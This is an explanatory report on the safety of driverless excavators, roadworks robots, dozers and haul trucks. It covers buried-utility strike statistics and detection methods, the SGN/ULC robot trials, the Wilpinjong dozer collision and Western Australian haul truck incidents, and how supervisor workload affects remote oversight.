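Even the detection area is designed for an excavator with a driver. Balfour Beatty asks for person detection out to 5 metres over 270 degrees around the machine, and the Sumitomo cameras cover the 270 degrees to the sides and rear. The operator is expected to watch the remaining 90 degrees in front of the cab, where the bucket is. A common excavator's arm reaches 9 or 10 metres, about twice the detection distance Balfour Beatty asks for.

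## Digging near buried pipes and cables: the SGN and ULC roadworks robot

The sensors that detect workers around an excavator can't detect what is buried in front of its bucket. A driverless excavator could stop correctly for every person on the site and still break a gas pipe half a metre down, as excavators with human operators often do.

The Common Ground Alliance, an American association that works to prevent this damage, collected 221,717 reports from the United States and Canada for 2025 in its DIRT database, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025* (2026). The Alliance's damage index, which starts at 100 in 2022, fell to 94 in 2023 and had risen to 102 by 2025. The Alliance also models a total for the United States, which was 668,999 incidents in 2025, according to Water Online's *New Report* (2026). It puts the yearly cost at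 $83.2 billion, only 5.9% of it for repairs. That estimate is based on a scenario drawn from some of the highest-reporting companies, so it is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

Buried pipes and cables in the United Kingdom are struck about 60,000 times a year, at a cost of £2.4 billion, according to Ordnance Survey's *How NUAR is helping make buried infrastructure safer to manage* (2026). NUAR is the National Underground Asset Register, a government map of these pipes and cables. The *NUAR Economics Benefits Paper* (2021) used the same 60,000 figure five years earlier, so it is probably an estimate carried forward rather than an annual count. That paper attributes 40% of strikes to electricity cables and 19% to gas pipes. Its cost table adds up to about £6.1 billion rather than £2.4 billion, which suggests that the cost is not well known.

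According to an estimate on NUAR's website, someone in the UK digs a hole for this kind of work every seven seconds. That is about 4.5 million holes a year, with roughly one pipe or cable strike for every 75.

In the United States, anyone planning to dig is supposed to notify a call centre. The owners of nearby lines then send a technician, called a locator, to find the lines and paint their positions on the ground. Cabling Installation & Maintenance lists ways this process can fail, some of which control software could prevent.

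| Cause of damage, 2025 | Share | What control software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notified the call centre | 22.3% | Refuse to start without a valid request |
| Crew dug too close after checking the marks | 14.8% | Keep the bucket away from the marked line |
| Locator did not mark the line | 14.2% | Nothing |
| Locator marked the wrong place | 9.2% | Nothing |
| Crew dug before exposing the line to check the marks | 7.2% | Wait for a recorded test hole |
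| Nobody answered the request for marking | 4.2% | Wait for an answer |
| Crew dug outside the requested area | 3.0% | Apply a geofence |
| Crew dug after the request expired | 2.2% | Refuse to start |

About half of the damage happens because people skip a step or dig where they shouldn't, which is a good argument for automation because impatience doesn't affect software. But missing, late or wrong marks account for 27.6% of the damage, and a machine that accurately follows a wrong mark will still dig in the wrong place. That share was 34% in 2023, according to testimony Emanuel Paris submitted to a US House committee, though that figure may group the causes differently.

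### How crews find a buried line

The standard British guidance is the Health and Safety Executive's *Avoiding danger from underground services* (2014). Under this guidance, crews start with the owners' plans, then search the ground with detectors, and finally dig carefully to expose the pipe or cable.

Plans of buried pipes and cables can be wrong or incomplete. A council may move the kerb that a pipe's position was measured from, or regrade the road so that the recorded depth no longer applies. Cables drawn as straight lines may not run straight. Plans usually leave out the small gas pipes that connect each house to the main. NUAR makes plans much quicker to obtain, but that doesn't make them more accurate. It holds about 80% of known data, and nobody knows how much buried infrastructure is unrecorded.

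Even so, only 2.16% of damages in the 2024 data that Heavy Equipment Guide reports were attributed to marks missing because of wrong records or maps. One likely reason is that a locator on site can often correct a bad plan. A machine that loaded the plan straight into its software would work without that correction.

Electromagnetic locators detect the magnetic field around a live cable, or a radio signal travelling along metal. The simplest kind misses a street-lighting cable in the daytime, when no current flows. Connecting a transmitter to the line makes the reading much more accurate. But these locators can't find a plastic pipe unless it was laid with a metal wire or an electronic tag, or someone pushes a transmitter through it. Few older plastic gas and water pipes have such a wire.

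*Ground-penetrating radar* can detect plastic. It sends radio pulses downwards and records echoes from places where the ground's electrical properties change. If an echo takes time *t* to return, the object's depth is

$$d = \frac{ct}{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

where *c* is the speed of light and ε, the soil's relative permittivity, measures how much the soil slows the pulse. Water raises ε sharply. An echo after 9 nanoseconds means a depth of 45 centimetres if ε is 9, but only 34 centimetres if rain has raised it to 16. An operator who doesn't adjust the setting will think the pipe is 11 centimetres deeper than it is.

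Wet clay also absorbs radar pulses, so radar that works well in dry sand may show nothing useful a metre down in clay. According to the US Federal Highway Administration, another electromagnetic method works in such soils but finds only metal lines or lines with a metal wire. The agency finds that combining methods works best. A plastic pipe in wet clay is still hard to find with any of these methods.

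A radar echo doesn't identify the object that caused it, so a boulder and a pipe can look alike in a single scan. Surveyors make several parallel scans and look for echoes that form a line, which requires a clear stretch of ground and some judgement. The Health and Safety Executive warns that false readings are most likely in ground with boulders or debris, or where people have dug often, and most city streets have ground like this.

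The only certain way to locate a buried pipe or cable is to expose it, either with hand tools or by *vacuum excavation*, in which a jet of air loosens the soil and a hose sucks it away. The safety guide *HSI 49 Vacuum Excavations* rates the vacuum method among the safest ways to dig around live utilities.

American engineers grade surveys from D to A under the ASCE 38 standard. The British guidance describes three levels that cover much the same steps.

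| American quality level | Evidence for the line's position | British level |
|---|---|---|
| D | Records only | Desktop study |
| C | Records matched to visible features, such as manhole covers | Part of a site investigation |
| B | Detectors on the surface | Site investigation |
| A | The exposed line, measured in a test hole | Physical identification |

Under the British guidance, crews should keep mechanical excavators at least 500 millimetres from a gas pipe once they know where it is. A firm that follows the guidance will normally be doing enough to comply with the law, though the guidance itself is not law. Many American states set a "tolerance zone" by law, commonly 18 or 24 inches (46 or 61 centimetres) on each side of a buried pipe or cable, in which crews must dig by hand or by another careful method.

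Ordinary obstacle avoidance doesn't work for digging near buried pipes. Above ground, planning software steers the arm through space that its sensors have measured and found empty, but a bucket has to dig through the material that hides the pipe. A radar scan that shows no pipe may mean that the ground is clear or that the radar couldn't penetrate it, so the system may not locate a pipe reliably until the bucket touches it.

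### How the roadworks robot digs

SGN, a British gas distribution company, tried to design a machine that avoids this problem. In 2018 it won funding for a Robotic Roadworks and Excavation System (RRES) in a competition run by the energy regulator, Ofgem. The New York firm ULC Technologies built the system, a battery-powered robot arm on a tracked base. The robot opens a small "keyhole" in the road, digs down to a gas main and attaches a fitting through which engineers can inspect or repair the pipe.

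The robot first scans the road by moving a sensor module over an area of 1.35 by 2.3 metres, the most its arm can reach (Machan, 2020, *Project Progress Report 7*). According to a datasheet from ULC Technologies (2020), the system combines radar and electromagnetic readings. Software turns the data into a three-dimensional model, using machine learning to sort the buried lines by material and diameter, and the team uses the model to choose where to dig. ULC Technologies promises in the datasheet that this will ensure "buried utilities are not damaged", but no combination of these detectors can guarantee that.

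Next the robot cuts the road with a chainsaw, along a path that software calculates beforehand. ULC tested the saw on reinforced concrete slabs 16 centimetres thick. An early version with a 7.5-kilowatt motor had difficulty cutting the steel bars inside. ULC moved to a 35-kilowatt motor, and a later version cut concrete twice as fast and went through the steel bars easily.

A saw that cuts steel bars easily will also cut a cable. Gas mains normally lie well below a slab of this thickness, but the Health and Safety Executive reports that cables encased in concrete are "not uncommon". It describes a worker who suffered severe burns after drilling into one that an earlier contractor had moved without recording it. Reinforced concrete also makes detection less reliable. Cutting may therefore be the robot's most dangerous step, because the software has only the surface scan to rely on at that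 point. According to SGN's *RRES*, the arm senses how hard the material is and adjusts its speed, but it does this to make the tool last longer.

The robot then lifts out the piece of road with a vacuum gripper. It can handle pieces of up to 225 kilograms, according to ENR's *Roadwork Robot Autonomously Digs Out, Repairs Buried Utility Lines*. In concrete 16 centimetres thick, that weight limit allows a round hole about 86 centimetres across.

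Below the road surface, the robot breaks up the soil with supersonic air jets and removes it with a vacuum hose instead of digging with a bucket. Air gets into the pores of soil and pushes the grains apart, but it mostly flows around a solid pipe. If the scan missed a pipe, the jets will probably uncover it undamaged, though the Health and Safety Executive warns that jets can damage old, fragile cables.

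The robot also digs in layers and can scan the bottom of the hole after each one, while sensors in the tool head check for nearby pipes and cables. Human crews likewise use a locator repeatedly during a dig. If a wrong assumption about the soil puts the radar's depth estimate off by 20%, the error is 15 centimetres for a pipe under 75 centimetres of soil, but only 2 centimetres when 10 centimetres remain.

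In the workshop, the jets broke up wet clay, but the clay packed together again in the hose and eventually blocked it. Radar also works worst in wet clay, so the robot may lose its best detector and its gentlest digging tool at the same time. If a crew then finished the hole with an ordinary excavator, they would be using a riskier tool where they knew least about what was underground.

Afterwards the robot compacts the soil in layers and puts the piece of road back. ENR describes people shovelling the soil into the hole while the robot compacts it, so they still work close to the arm.

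SGN's descriptions often mention "AI", and machine learning does help to interpret the scans. But in the published account of the cutting, the arm follows a calculated path, not a learned control policy like the one ETH Zurich trained. The robot's safety depends mainly on the choice of tool and on repeated measurement, and engineers can examine both.

### What the trials established

SGN's *RRES Project Progress Report 1* (2019) describes plans for two field tests, one on a dead pipe and one on a live gas main. By 2020 Machan was describing the second as a test on a "representative live gas main", which could mean a main built for the purpose. SGN and ULC unveiled the robot in May 2022 (Leonida, 2022, *SGN and ULC Technologies Unveil World’s First Robotics Roadworks System*). Its first British trial was on SGN's network in Epsom, Surrey, according to the company's *World-first robotic roadworks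 system being trialled in the UK*.

According to the project's entry in an Energy Networks Association register, the prototype autonomously scanned, cut, dug, refilled the hole and changed its own tools. The entry describes the technology as "a step improvement" on conventional methods in safety, environmental effects and efficiency, and mentions spin-off projects to bring it to market.

The entry does not give the number of holes dug, the share of buried lines the scan found or the number of strikes. It is good evidence that the robot can do the whole job, but weak evidence that it strikes fewer pipes than a careful crew with a vacuum hose. SGN could settle part of this fairly cheaply by digging about 225 holes with the robot. If there were no strikes, that would show with 95% confidence that the robot does better than the national average of one strike in 75 holes. That average includes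 crews who never looked at a plan, so showing that the robot beats a careful crew would take more holes.

Finding its own gas main is also an easier test for SGN than finding other owners' cables and pipes around it, because SGN has records of the main. According to Compact Equipment's *Common Ground Alliance Publishes New Damage Reporting Data*, water and sewer work caused 27% of the damage to gas lines in 2025, telecom and cable work 20%, and construction and development 17%.

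### Telling a pipe from a stone by force

An excavator with a learned digging policy has almost the opposite design. It digs with a steel bucket, and a policy like those from ETH Zurich responds to the ground mainly through the forces on the arm, so it would have to detect a pipe from those forces before breaking it.

A plastic gas pipe to a house, 32 millimetres across with a wall 3 millimetres thick, has about 270 square millimetres of plastic in cross-section. Polyethylene starts to stretch permanently at about 20 newtons per square millimetre, so a pull of 5.5 kilonewtons can damage the pipe. If a bucket tooth hooks the pipe in the middle, both sides resist, and the arm meets at most about 11 kilonewtons. In the hard soil that the ETH boulder team simulated, cohesion alone put 29 kilonewtons on the bucket, before counting the factors that normally raise it further. A pipe about to fail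 would therefore add well under half as much resistance as the soil already does, and the soil's resistance varies throughout a scoop.

In loose sand, the extra force from a pipe would stand out, but a stone would produce it too. With enough examples, a neural network could perhaps learn to tell the two apart by how the force develops, because a stone tends to shift suddenly while a plastic pipe stretches. But by the time the stretching was measurable, the pipe might already need replacing. With a live cable, the force may give no useful warning, since a sharp tooth only has to pierce the insulation to cause an explosive arc.

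The arm also reacts too slowly. The boulder policy issues a command every sixth of a second, and the hydraulics can add another 0.2 seconds of delay. At 0.6 metres per second, the bucket can travel up to 22 centimetres after touching the pipe before it starts to slow down. Digging at 5 centimetres per second would cut this to about 2 centimetres, but each scoop would take twelve times as long. That might be acceptable for the last few scoops near a marked line, though a vacuum hose would still be gentler.

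ETH's *ExT* network learned to free a jammed bucket, but the task didn't require identifying what had caused the jam. A useful test for streets would involve burying plastic pipes, cables and stones in several soils and counting how many of the pipes and cables remained undamaged. It would also need runs with nothing buried, to measure false stops.

Crews often surround a gas pipe with sand or fine soil, which is softer than the ground around it. A policy that digs more steeply in soft ground, as ETH's boulder policy did, might push deepest where the pipe lies. A human operator may notice the change of colour, or a strip of plastic warning tape, and stop. The *ExT* network has no camera input, so it cannot detect either.

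Radar could give earlier warning if an excavator carried an antenna and scanned the trench between scoops, as the roadworks robot does between layers. The arm would have to hold the antenna close to the ground and pause for each scan. A safety layer could then block the next scoop if an echo appeared in its path. It would not need to distinguish pipes from stones, so it would block many scoops in stony ground.

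People currently fill part of this gap. The British guidance calls for a second person who can see into the hole from outside the arm's reach and warn the driver. Without a driver, that person needs a control that stops the machine immediately. An empty cab does remove one danger, since a driver who climbs down after hitting a live cable risks electrocution. But someone still has to recognise a strike. A driver might smell gas, but software that detected only a brief rise in resistance could keep digging while gas was already travelling along the pipe into a house.

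### An error budget for a marked pipe

Suppose the software simply keeps the bucket 500 millimetres from a painted mark. Three errors then decide whether the bucket reaches the pipe: the mark may be off, the satellite receiver may misplace the machine, and the machine may miscalculate where its bucket tip is. If the errors are independent, their standard deviations combine as

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{mark}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{satellite}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{bucket}}^2}$$

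The figures here are assumed, not measured. The satellite error is 20 millimetres, which is reasonable for a receiver with local corrections and a clear sky. The bucket error is 30 millimetres, the result of misreading the boom angle by 0.2 degrees at a reach of 9 metres. The marking error varies by table row, and all the errors follow a bell curve. The table gives the chance that the pipe is at least 500 millimetres closer to the bucket than the software calculates.

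| Marking error (standard deviation) | Combined error | Chance of reaching the pipe | Same chance with a perfect machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 106 mm | 1 in 780,000 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 150 mm | 154 mm | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 250 mm | 253 mm | 1 in 42 | 1 in 44 |

When the marks are poor, even a machine that makes no errors barely improves the odds. A better satellite receiver would therefore help the contractor little, because the main error is in the marks. Under an 18-inch tolerance zone, the chance in the bottom row rises to about 1 in 28.

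If a crew digs a test hole to expose the pipe and surveys it to within 20 millimetres, the combined error falls to about 41 millimetres, well within the 500-millimetre margin. This holds only at the hole, because the pipe may bend a few metres further on. Under the British guidance, the 500 millimetres is measured from the pipe, not from the paint marks on the ground, and crews should locate plastic gas pipes by hand digging before a mechanical excavator starts.

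There is less room for error in depth. The pipe to a house normally has about 450 millimetres of cover, or 375 on private property, and may have less. Suppose a machine digs to a depth of 300 millimetres over a pipe that radar places at 450, leaving a margin of 150. A 20% error in the assumed ε would change the estimated depth by about 10%, or 45 millimetres, but wet and dry patches can easily double that error. With a depth error of 90 millimetres, a vertical satellite error of 40 and a bucket error of 30, the combined error is about 103 millimetres, and the bucket would reach the pipe about once in 14 attempts.

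These calculations don't cover unmarked utility lines. In the 2025 reports, unmarked lines accounted for 18.4% of the damage, twice the 9.2% for wrongly marked ones. A wider margin around the painted marks doesn't protect unmarked lines, so the machine has to find them as it digs or use a tool that can touch them without breaking them.

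## Automated machines that hit crewed ones: the Wilpinjong dozer and two haul truck incidents

An automated machine can hit an object in plain view, just as it can hit an unmarked pipe, if the object is missing from the data that guides the machine. On 27 May 2019, at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, Australia, a driverless bulldozer reversed into a 120-tonne excavator with a driver in the cab. Neither the dozer's software nor the person supervising it had the excavator's position.

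The dozer was programmed and did not use a learned control policy. It was reversing towards a set of satellite coordinates and kept driving towards them after it hit the excavator. The fullest account is the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), which the state agency prepared with the mine and worker representatives.

### Slots, geofences and an excavator inside them

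Wilpinjong uses bulldozers to push away the rock and soil above the coal. Each dozer works in a lane called a slot, pushing material forward and then reversing to the back of the slot, near the steep face of the pit, to start again. A supervisor assigns the slot and makes the first push by remote control. The dozer then repeats the push on its own for up to 12 passes, after which the supervisor has to reconnect before it will continue. If a pass takes two or three minutes, a dozer can work for about half an hour without anyone attending to it.

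The working area was about 300 metres long and 135 metres wide and had 30 slots, so each slot was about 10 metres wide. A crewed excavator also had to work there, clearing loose material from the strip behind the slots. It normally worked in one half of the area while the dozers worked in the other, and then they swapped. The excavator heaped the cleared material into a windrow that separated it from the dozers.

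Two geofences surrounded the area. The outer one sounded an alarm when a vehicle with Leica tracking equipment crossed it, but could not stop the vehicle. The inner one, part of Caterpillar's control system, stopped any driverless dozer that started to leave. Because the excavator and the dozers were all inside, neither geofence protected the excavator's driver, even when both worked correctly.

### The collision in slot 16

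At the start of the shift, the excavator driver saw a windrow behind slot 16. At about 10:30 am, a production supervisor and a mine examiner inspected the area, and the supervisor sent the excavator to build a bank along the top of the pit face. The driver stopped for lunch at about 12:30 pm. After lunch, the driver discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee who was supervising the dozers and the trainee's instructor, but they didn't discuss where each dozer was. The driver believed that all three dozers had moved to the southern end.

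At 1:30 pm the excavator re-entered from the north and worked southwards along the pit face, scraping down loose rock. A windrow, a long heap of earth, stood between it and the slots. One dozer, DZ2003, was still working in slot 16, about 50 metres from the other two, and the windrow hid it from the excavator driver. The windrow ended just before slot 16, and the driver continued past it, facing the wall.

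The trainee was in the control room, a trailer fitted with screens, watching one of the southern dozers. When the other southern dozer stopped pushing, the trainee switched to it and began looking for the fault. Meanwhile, DZ2003 finished a push and started to reverse. *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019), the NSW Resources Regulator's first account of the accident, gives DZ2003's reversing speed as about 7 km/h.

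At about 1:40 pm the dozer struck the back of the excavator and pushed it 1.5 metres sideways into the foot of the pit face. The excavator could slide no further, but the dozer hit it several more times as it kept driving toward its target point. The dozer's tracks then lost their grip. After they had slipped for five seconds, the control system registered a fault and stopped the dozer, about 14 seconds after the first contact.

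The excavator driver could stop the dozer only by calling the control room. The driver tried, but the radio was on the wrong channel and the channels were busy. By the time the call got through, the dozer had already stopped. The driver was uninjured, but the collision had damaged the excavator's ladder, so the crew had to help the driver down.

The excavator was the smallest model that the mine used among the dozers, and its cab sat at about the same height as the heavy steel ripper box on the back of the dozer. The mine had previously used larger excavators there but considered them less efficient.

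The dozer had no response to the collision itself, which is also worrying. It stopped only because its tracks slipped, and they slipped because the 120-tonne machine it had hit was jammed against a rock wall. Pushing a 2.5-tonne pickup along the same ground would take about a fiftieth of the force, and pushing a person would take hardly any. The dozer would probably have driven over either of them and completed its pass normally.

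A simple programmed rule might have shortened the collision with the excavator. A dozer meets strong resistance when it pushes forward but little when it reverses over ground it has just cleared, so software could immediately treat unusual resistance in reverse as a fault. This would do little to protect a person on foot.

### Why so many defences failed together

| Defence | Why it did not prevent or shorten the collision |
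|---|---|
| Outer geofence | It warned only about vehicles crossing the edge |
| Inner geofence | It only kept the dozers in |
| Position tracking | The excavator had no Caterpillar unit, and a damaged boom sensor had disabled its Leica unit |
| Windrow | It was missing behind slot 16, and inspections did not pick up the gap |
| Rule against entering an active slot | The driver did not know that slot 16 was active |
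| Planning talk after lunch | Nobody mentioned DZ2003's position |
| Cameras overlooking the whole area | Nobody had reset them, and their picture shared a screen with the Leica map |
| Cameras on the dozer | The trainee had selected another dozer |
| Radio | Wrong channel and too much traffic |

Many of the defences on this list depended on the same piece of information, so they could fail together. Because the excavator's tracking was out of action, its driver and the trainee had to tell each other where they were working. Once the driver wrongly believed the dozers had gone south, the rule about active slots couldn't help, because the driver would have thought it was being followed.

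The windrow mattered because it did not depend on what the driver believed. According to the regulator's first account, it was meant to show workers that they were entering the dozers' area, so it was as much a sign as a barrier. It was also hard to maintain because the dozers moved often. The crew had made at least five remote-controlled moves by 1:30 pm that day, an unusually high number. The mine had gone from one driverless dozer in 2015 to four in 2018, but it had not considered in its risk assessment whether the extra dozers required extra protection.

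That assessment identified collision avoidance as a possible addition to the windrow, but the mine rejected it as not "reasonably practicable". Under Australian safety law, that test involves weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the protection available, and then considering the cost of that protection. The driverless dozers already had collision avoidance, but the crewed excavator did not, so the dozers' system couldn't detect it.

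The mine's judgement is hard to defend in hindsight. International Coal News quotes Peabody, the mine's owner, as saying it had made the engineering changes before the regulator's report came out in October 2019, little more than four months after the collision. The technology evidently existed, although the cost of the changes isn't public and the collision itself was new evidence of the risk.

The NSW Resources Regulator found no material breach of safety law in its preliminary assessment, but it said that companies tend to assume their existing protection is adequate if no accident has happened yet. It wants them to ask "why not?" about an additional control instead of asking why they should have it. The regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists proximity detection and collision avoidance among the critical controls that inspectors look for where driverless and crewed equipment could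 collide.

### The 25-metre alert and the 20-metre stop

Wilpinjong fitted the excavator with satellite tracking. The system triggers an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator and automatically stops the dozer at 20 metres, with both distances measured from the centre on which the excavator's upper body turns. It also stops a dozer if the excavator enters the dozer's active slot.

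At 7 km/h, a dozer covers the 5 metres between the circles in 2.6 seconds, which is too little time for a supervisor busy with another machine to react. Preventing a collision therefore depends almost entirely on the automatic stop. With a one-second delay, the dozer should need less than 3 metres to halt on reasonable ground, so a 20-metre circle leaves a good margin even after allowing for the size of both machines.

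Everyone who enters the area must now carry a portable device that stops all driverless dozers within 400 metres. The device wouldn't have prevented the first contact at Wilpinjong, since the driver didn't see the dozer coming, but it could have ended the collision in a couple of seconds instead of 14. The mine also requires crewed machines to stay at least two slots away from an active one. It gave the overview cameras their own screen and added a check before work starts that the geofences and stop systems are on.

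The new circles still depend on a working signal from the excavator, and on the day of the accident a damaged sensor had disabled the excavator's only tracking unit. The safe design would stop the dozers whenever that signal is lost. The regulator's report describes the check before work, but not how the dozers respond if the signal fails mid-shift.

The regulator says the mine no longer needs windrows inside the area. The change is understandable, because crews had struggled to maintain them, but it removes the one barrier that would still work if the electronics failed. The portable devices don't fully replace that barrier for people on foot, because someone has to see the danger and press the button. A building site would also have to equip hired machines and delivery trucks that may be there for only an hour.

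### Report 226: a junction that was only in the software

The dozers' control system at Wilpinjong did not include the excavator. An earlier accident in Western Australia involved a junction that was in the control system but had not been marked on the ground. WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* (Significant Incident Report No. 226) describes the accident, which happened during a night shift at an open-pit mine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as Jimblebar and the date as 16 August 2014.

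A controller directed a driverless truck to turn right and drive round a loop to position it under an excavator's bucket. The truck followed a programmed route, not a learned policy. Engineers had released the loop for use in the control system, but the new junction had no signs or markings, and nobody had told drivers about it. The truck turned across the path of a crewed water cart approaching from the opposite direction.

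The truck detected the water cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The water cart's driver tried to swerve and suffered minor injuries. A screen in the cab showed the truck's planned path, but the driver wasn't fully aware of it.

In the Western Australian summaries, Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 18 incidents in which a crewed vehicle entered a driverless truck's assigned path and made the truck brake. Seven of these ended in a collision. Such intrusions were the most common type of incident with the trucks, ahead of slides on wet roads.

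The screens in the crewed vehicles did not always keep drivers clear of trucks, and even a display with the right information can distract a driver from the road. In March 2016, a water cart driver saw a truck on the screen, thought there was room to turn, and collided with it. In June 2019, another driver misread a truck's position on the map while a lighting tower shone into the windscreen, and stopped 3 metres from the truck. In a third case, a driver was looking at the screen, which was mounted between the front seats, and the two vehicles stopped about 4 metres apart.

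Drivers may also come to rely on the trucks to stop, which could be fatal on a wet road. In January 2018, a light vehicle failed to give way and passed less than 10 metres in front of a truck, which had already braked. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably trusted the truck to brake.

A geofence likewise works only if its coordinates are correct. In May 2018, a driverless drill rig crossed a line of cones into an area where a crewed rig was working. Its updated software boundary was wrong, so it never left its geofence. The driverless rig stopped about 15 metres from the crewed one after workers called the control room.

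### Report 286: trucks that restarted as people climbed aboard

On 29 December 2019, a trailer that supplied wireless coverage to a fleet of driverless haul trucks failed. Two of the trucks stopped, and the mine sent two operators to board them and drive them away. This nearly killed someone, and *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021) explains why. It is Significant Incident Report No. 286 from DMIRS, then Western Australia's mining regulator. These trucks, too, were programmed machines.

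The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connections, and the system surrounded each of those vehicles with a "safety bubble" that the trucks could not enter. These trucks were still connected, but staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and could not move by themselves.

Staff then switched off the disconnected vehicles in the system, which removed their bubbles one by one. When the last bubble disappeared, nothing was holding the trucks, so they resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab of one truck and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

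These trucks restarted automatically as soon as the reason for stopping had gone, whereas a factory robot waits for someone to press a reset button. Automatic restarting is convenient when a truck has stopped for a passing vehicle, but it means a stationary truck isn't necessarily safe to approach. The trucks were in "exception mode", in which they could set off again, rather than "suspended". Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators didn't notice them.

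DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. A physical lock would be a stronger safeguard than better lights. For example, a person could turn a switch at the foot of the ladder to hold the truck still until they turned it back.

Each part of the system worked as designed, including the stop, the bubble and the restart, so an analysis of how often parts fail would have missed the danger. Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend adding other methods for such cases, such as *system-theoretic process analysis*, in which engineers list the commands that people and software can give and ask when each would be dangerous even if it worked correctly. Here, engineers would ask what happens if someone switches off a disconnected vehicle while a colleague is standing beside a truck.

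### One supervisor, several machines

The trainee at Wilpinjong could see the rear view from every dozer on camera. The main screen showed four pictures from the selected dozer, and a side panel showed two small ones from each of the others. At 7 km/h, DZ2003 took about 10 seconds to cover its last 20 metres. To prevent the collision, the trainee would have had to look away from the faulty dozer in that time, notice the excavator in a small picture and stop the right machine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider it understandable that the trainee didn't do this.

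Three machines is a modest number for one person to supervise. In 2023 the same reviewers watched a person in Brisbane supervise dozers at a mine 600 miles away, using a system that allows up to four dozers per person. Haul truck controllers each look after about 25 trucks. One called the work "relentless", and a researcher who observed several control rooms saw controllers work up to six hours without a break.

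A rough calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose each machine needs the supervisor's help for a share *f* of the time, independently of the others. If one machine out of *n* gets into danger without raising an alarm, the chance that at least one of the others is occupying the supervisor at that moment is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^{n-1}$$

| Share of time each machine needs help | 3 machines | 4 machines | 25 machines |
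|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 21% |
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 71% |
| 10% | 19% | 27% | 92% |

In practice, requests come in clusters, because a network fault or heavy rain can stop half a fleet at once. This leaves the supervisor more quiet time overall but overloads them when help matters most. The table is also based on the assumption that an idle supervisor is watching the right machine.

Experiments confirm that performance falls as the number of requests rises. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided simulated driverless cars through roadworks, with one to four cars needing help at the same time. They had two minutes and no previous experience of remote control. As the number of cars rose from one to four, people missed more requests and left cars waiting longer, and their average workload rating rose from 5.5 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale.

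Participants rated their workload at 6.1 on average when they chose between routes suggested by the software, compared with 9.7 when they drew the route with a mouse. They also missed far fewer requests when choosing suggested routes. This suggests that a limit on machines per supervisor should depend on the task and the screen.

Wilpinjong was harder to supervise than this test, in that DZ2003 showed no sign of trouble before it hit the excavator, while the simulated cars requested help and avoided collisions by themselves. A request from the faulty dozer drew the trainee's attention away from DZ2003. If a control room directs operators' attention to machines that report faults, they will tend to neglect a machine that is working normally but heading towards an obstacle it hasn't detected.

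Long periods without trouble make this worse. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites evidence that drivers watch the road less even with ordinary driver-assistance systems, and notes that taking over promptly depends on attention, which varies greatly from person to person. *Attune* (2026), on tools for measuring robot operators' attention, lists misdirected attention and high workload among the effects of a badly designed remote interface. A supervisor who has watched a dozer make eleven uneventful passes is in a similar position to a driver on a quiet motorway, though neither source is about dozers.

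Alerts that don't rely on sight may help. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vest that vibrates to show where a hazard is in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Eighteen people monitored a simulated vehicle or drone while up to three others approached it from about 50 metres away. With the vest, they rated their awareness higher than with screens alone, and their workload did not rise.

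That is encouraging, but the participants watched one vehicle at a time, expected a hazard in every short trial, and rated their own awareness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found such ratings to reflect confidence more than accuracy. The vest also works only if software has already located the hazard. At Wilpinjong the system had no position for the excavator, so the vest would not have vibrated.

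Supervisors are useful for deciding what a stopped machine should do next, but they are a poor substitute for a protective stop. According to earlier work cited by Colley and colleagues, expecting a remote operator to take over within seconds is unsafe at high speed, and takeovers are acceptable only below about 16 km/h or once the vehicle has stopped. The dozer was moving at less than half that speed, and its supervisor still had no realistic chance to intervene in time.

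### What learned control would change

The dozers and trucks in these three accidents did as programmed, so the accidents provide little evidence of how often a learned control policy would make a bad decision. Most of the remedies still apply to machines controlled by a learned policy. An excavator of this kind also needs the positions of the crewed machines around it, a geofence with the right coordinates, and a stop that lasts until a person cancels it. Wilpinjong's inner geofence is a good model for a safety layer because it checks the dozer's position and can stop the dozer regardless of which software is driving.

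Software trained to recognise machines could have helped DZ2003 detect the excavator in its path. The dozer had a rear-facing camera but did not stop. An ordinary obstacle sensor would have had trouble because every pass ended near a rock wall and sometimes a windrow, and a dozer that stopped for those could not do its job. A trained network could tell an excavator from a rock face, which should be much easier than recognising a crouching worker. At 7 km/h, detecting the excavator from even 5 metres away would have left enough room to stop, as long as dust didn't hide it.

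But engineers could add this kind of learned detection to a programmed dozer, so it isn't an argument for letting a learned policy drive. One advantage of the programmed dozer was that it stayed in its slot, so anyone who knew which slots were active could work out where it would go. The rule about keeping two slots away relies on this predictability.

A learned policy that chooses its own movements may have no planned path to show on another driver's screen. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a warning that systems using machine learning can fail in unexpected ways and that engineers need new methods to assess them. One solution is to have a conventional planner set the path, as ETH Zurich did with its material handler. Otherwise, crewed machines have to stay clear of everything the learned machine could reach before it stops. For an excavator with a 10-metre reach that travels at up to 1.5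 metres per second and takes two seconds to stop, that area is a circle with a 13-metre radius, compared with a lane 10 metres wide at Wilpinjong.

After a collision, a machine running a learned policy could behave better or worse than the dozer, which kept pushing for 14 seconds. ETH's *ExT* network learned to pull back from immovable objects, which would release a trapped excavator sooner. But it was trained to free itself and go on digging, so a policy trained this way might pull back from a crewed machine and then swing into it again.

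## An excavator with no operator and no barriers: Bedrock Robotics in Texas and Nevada

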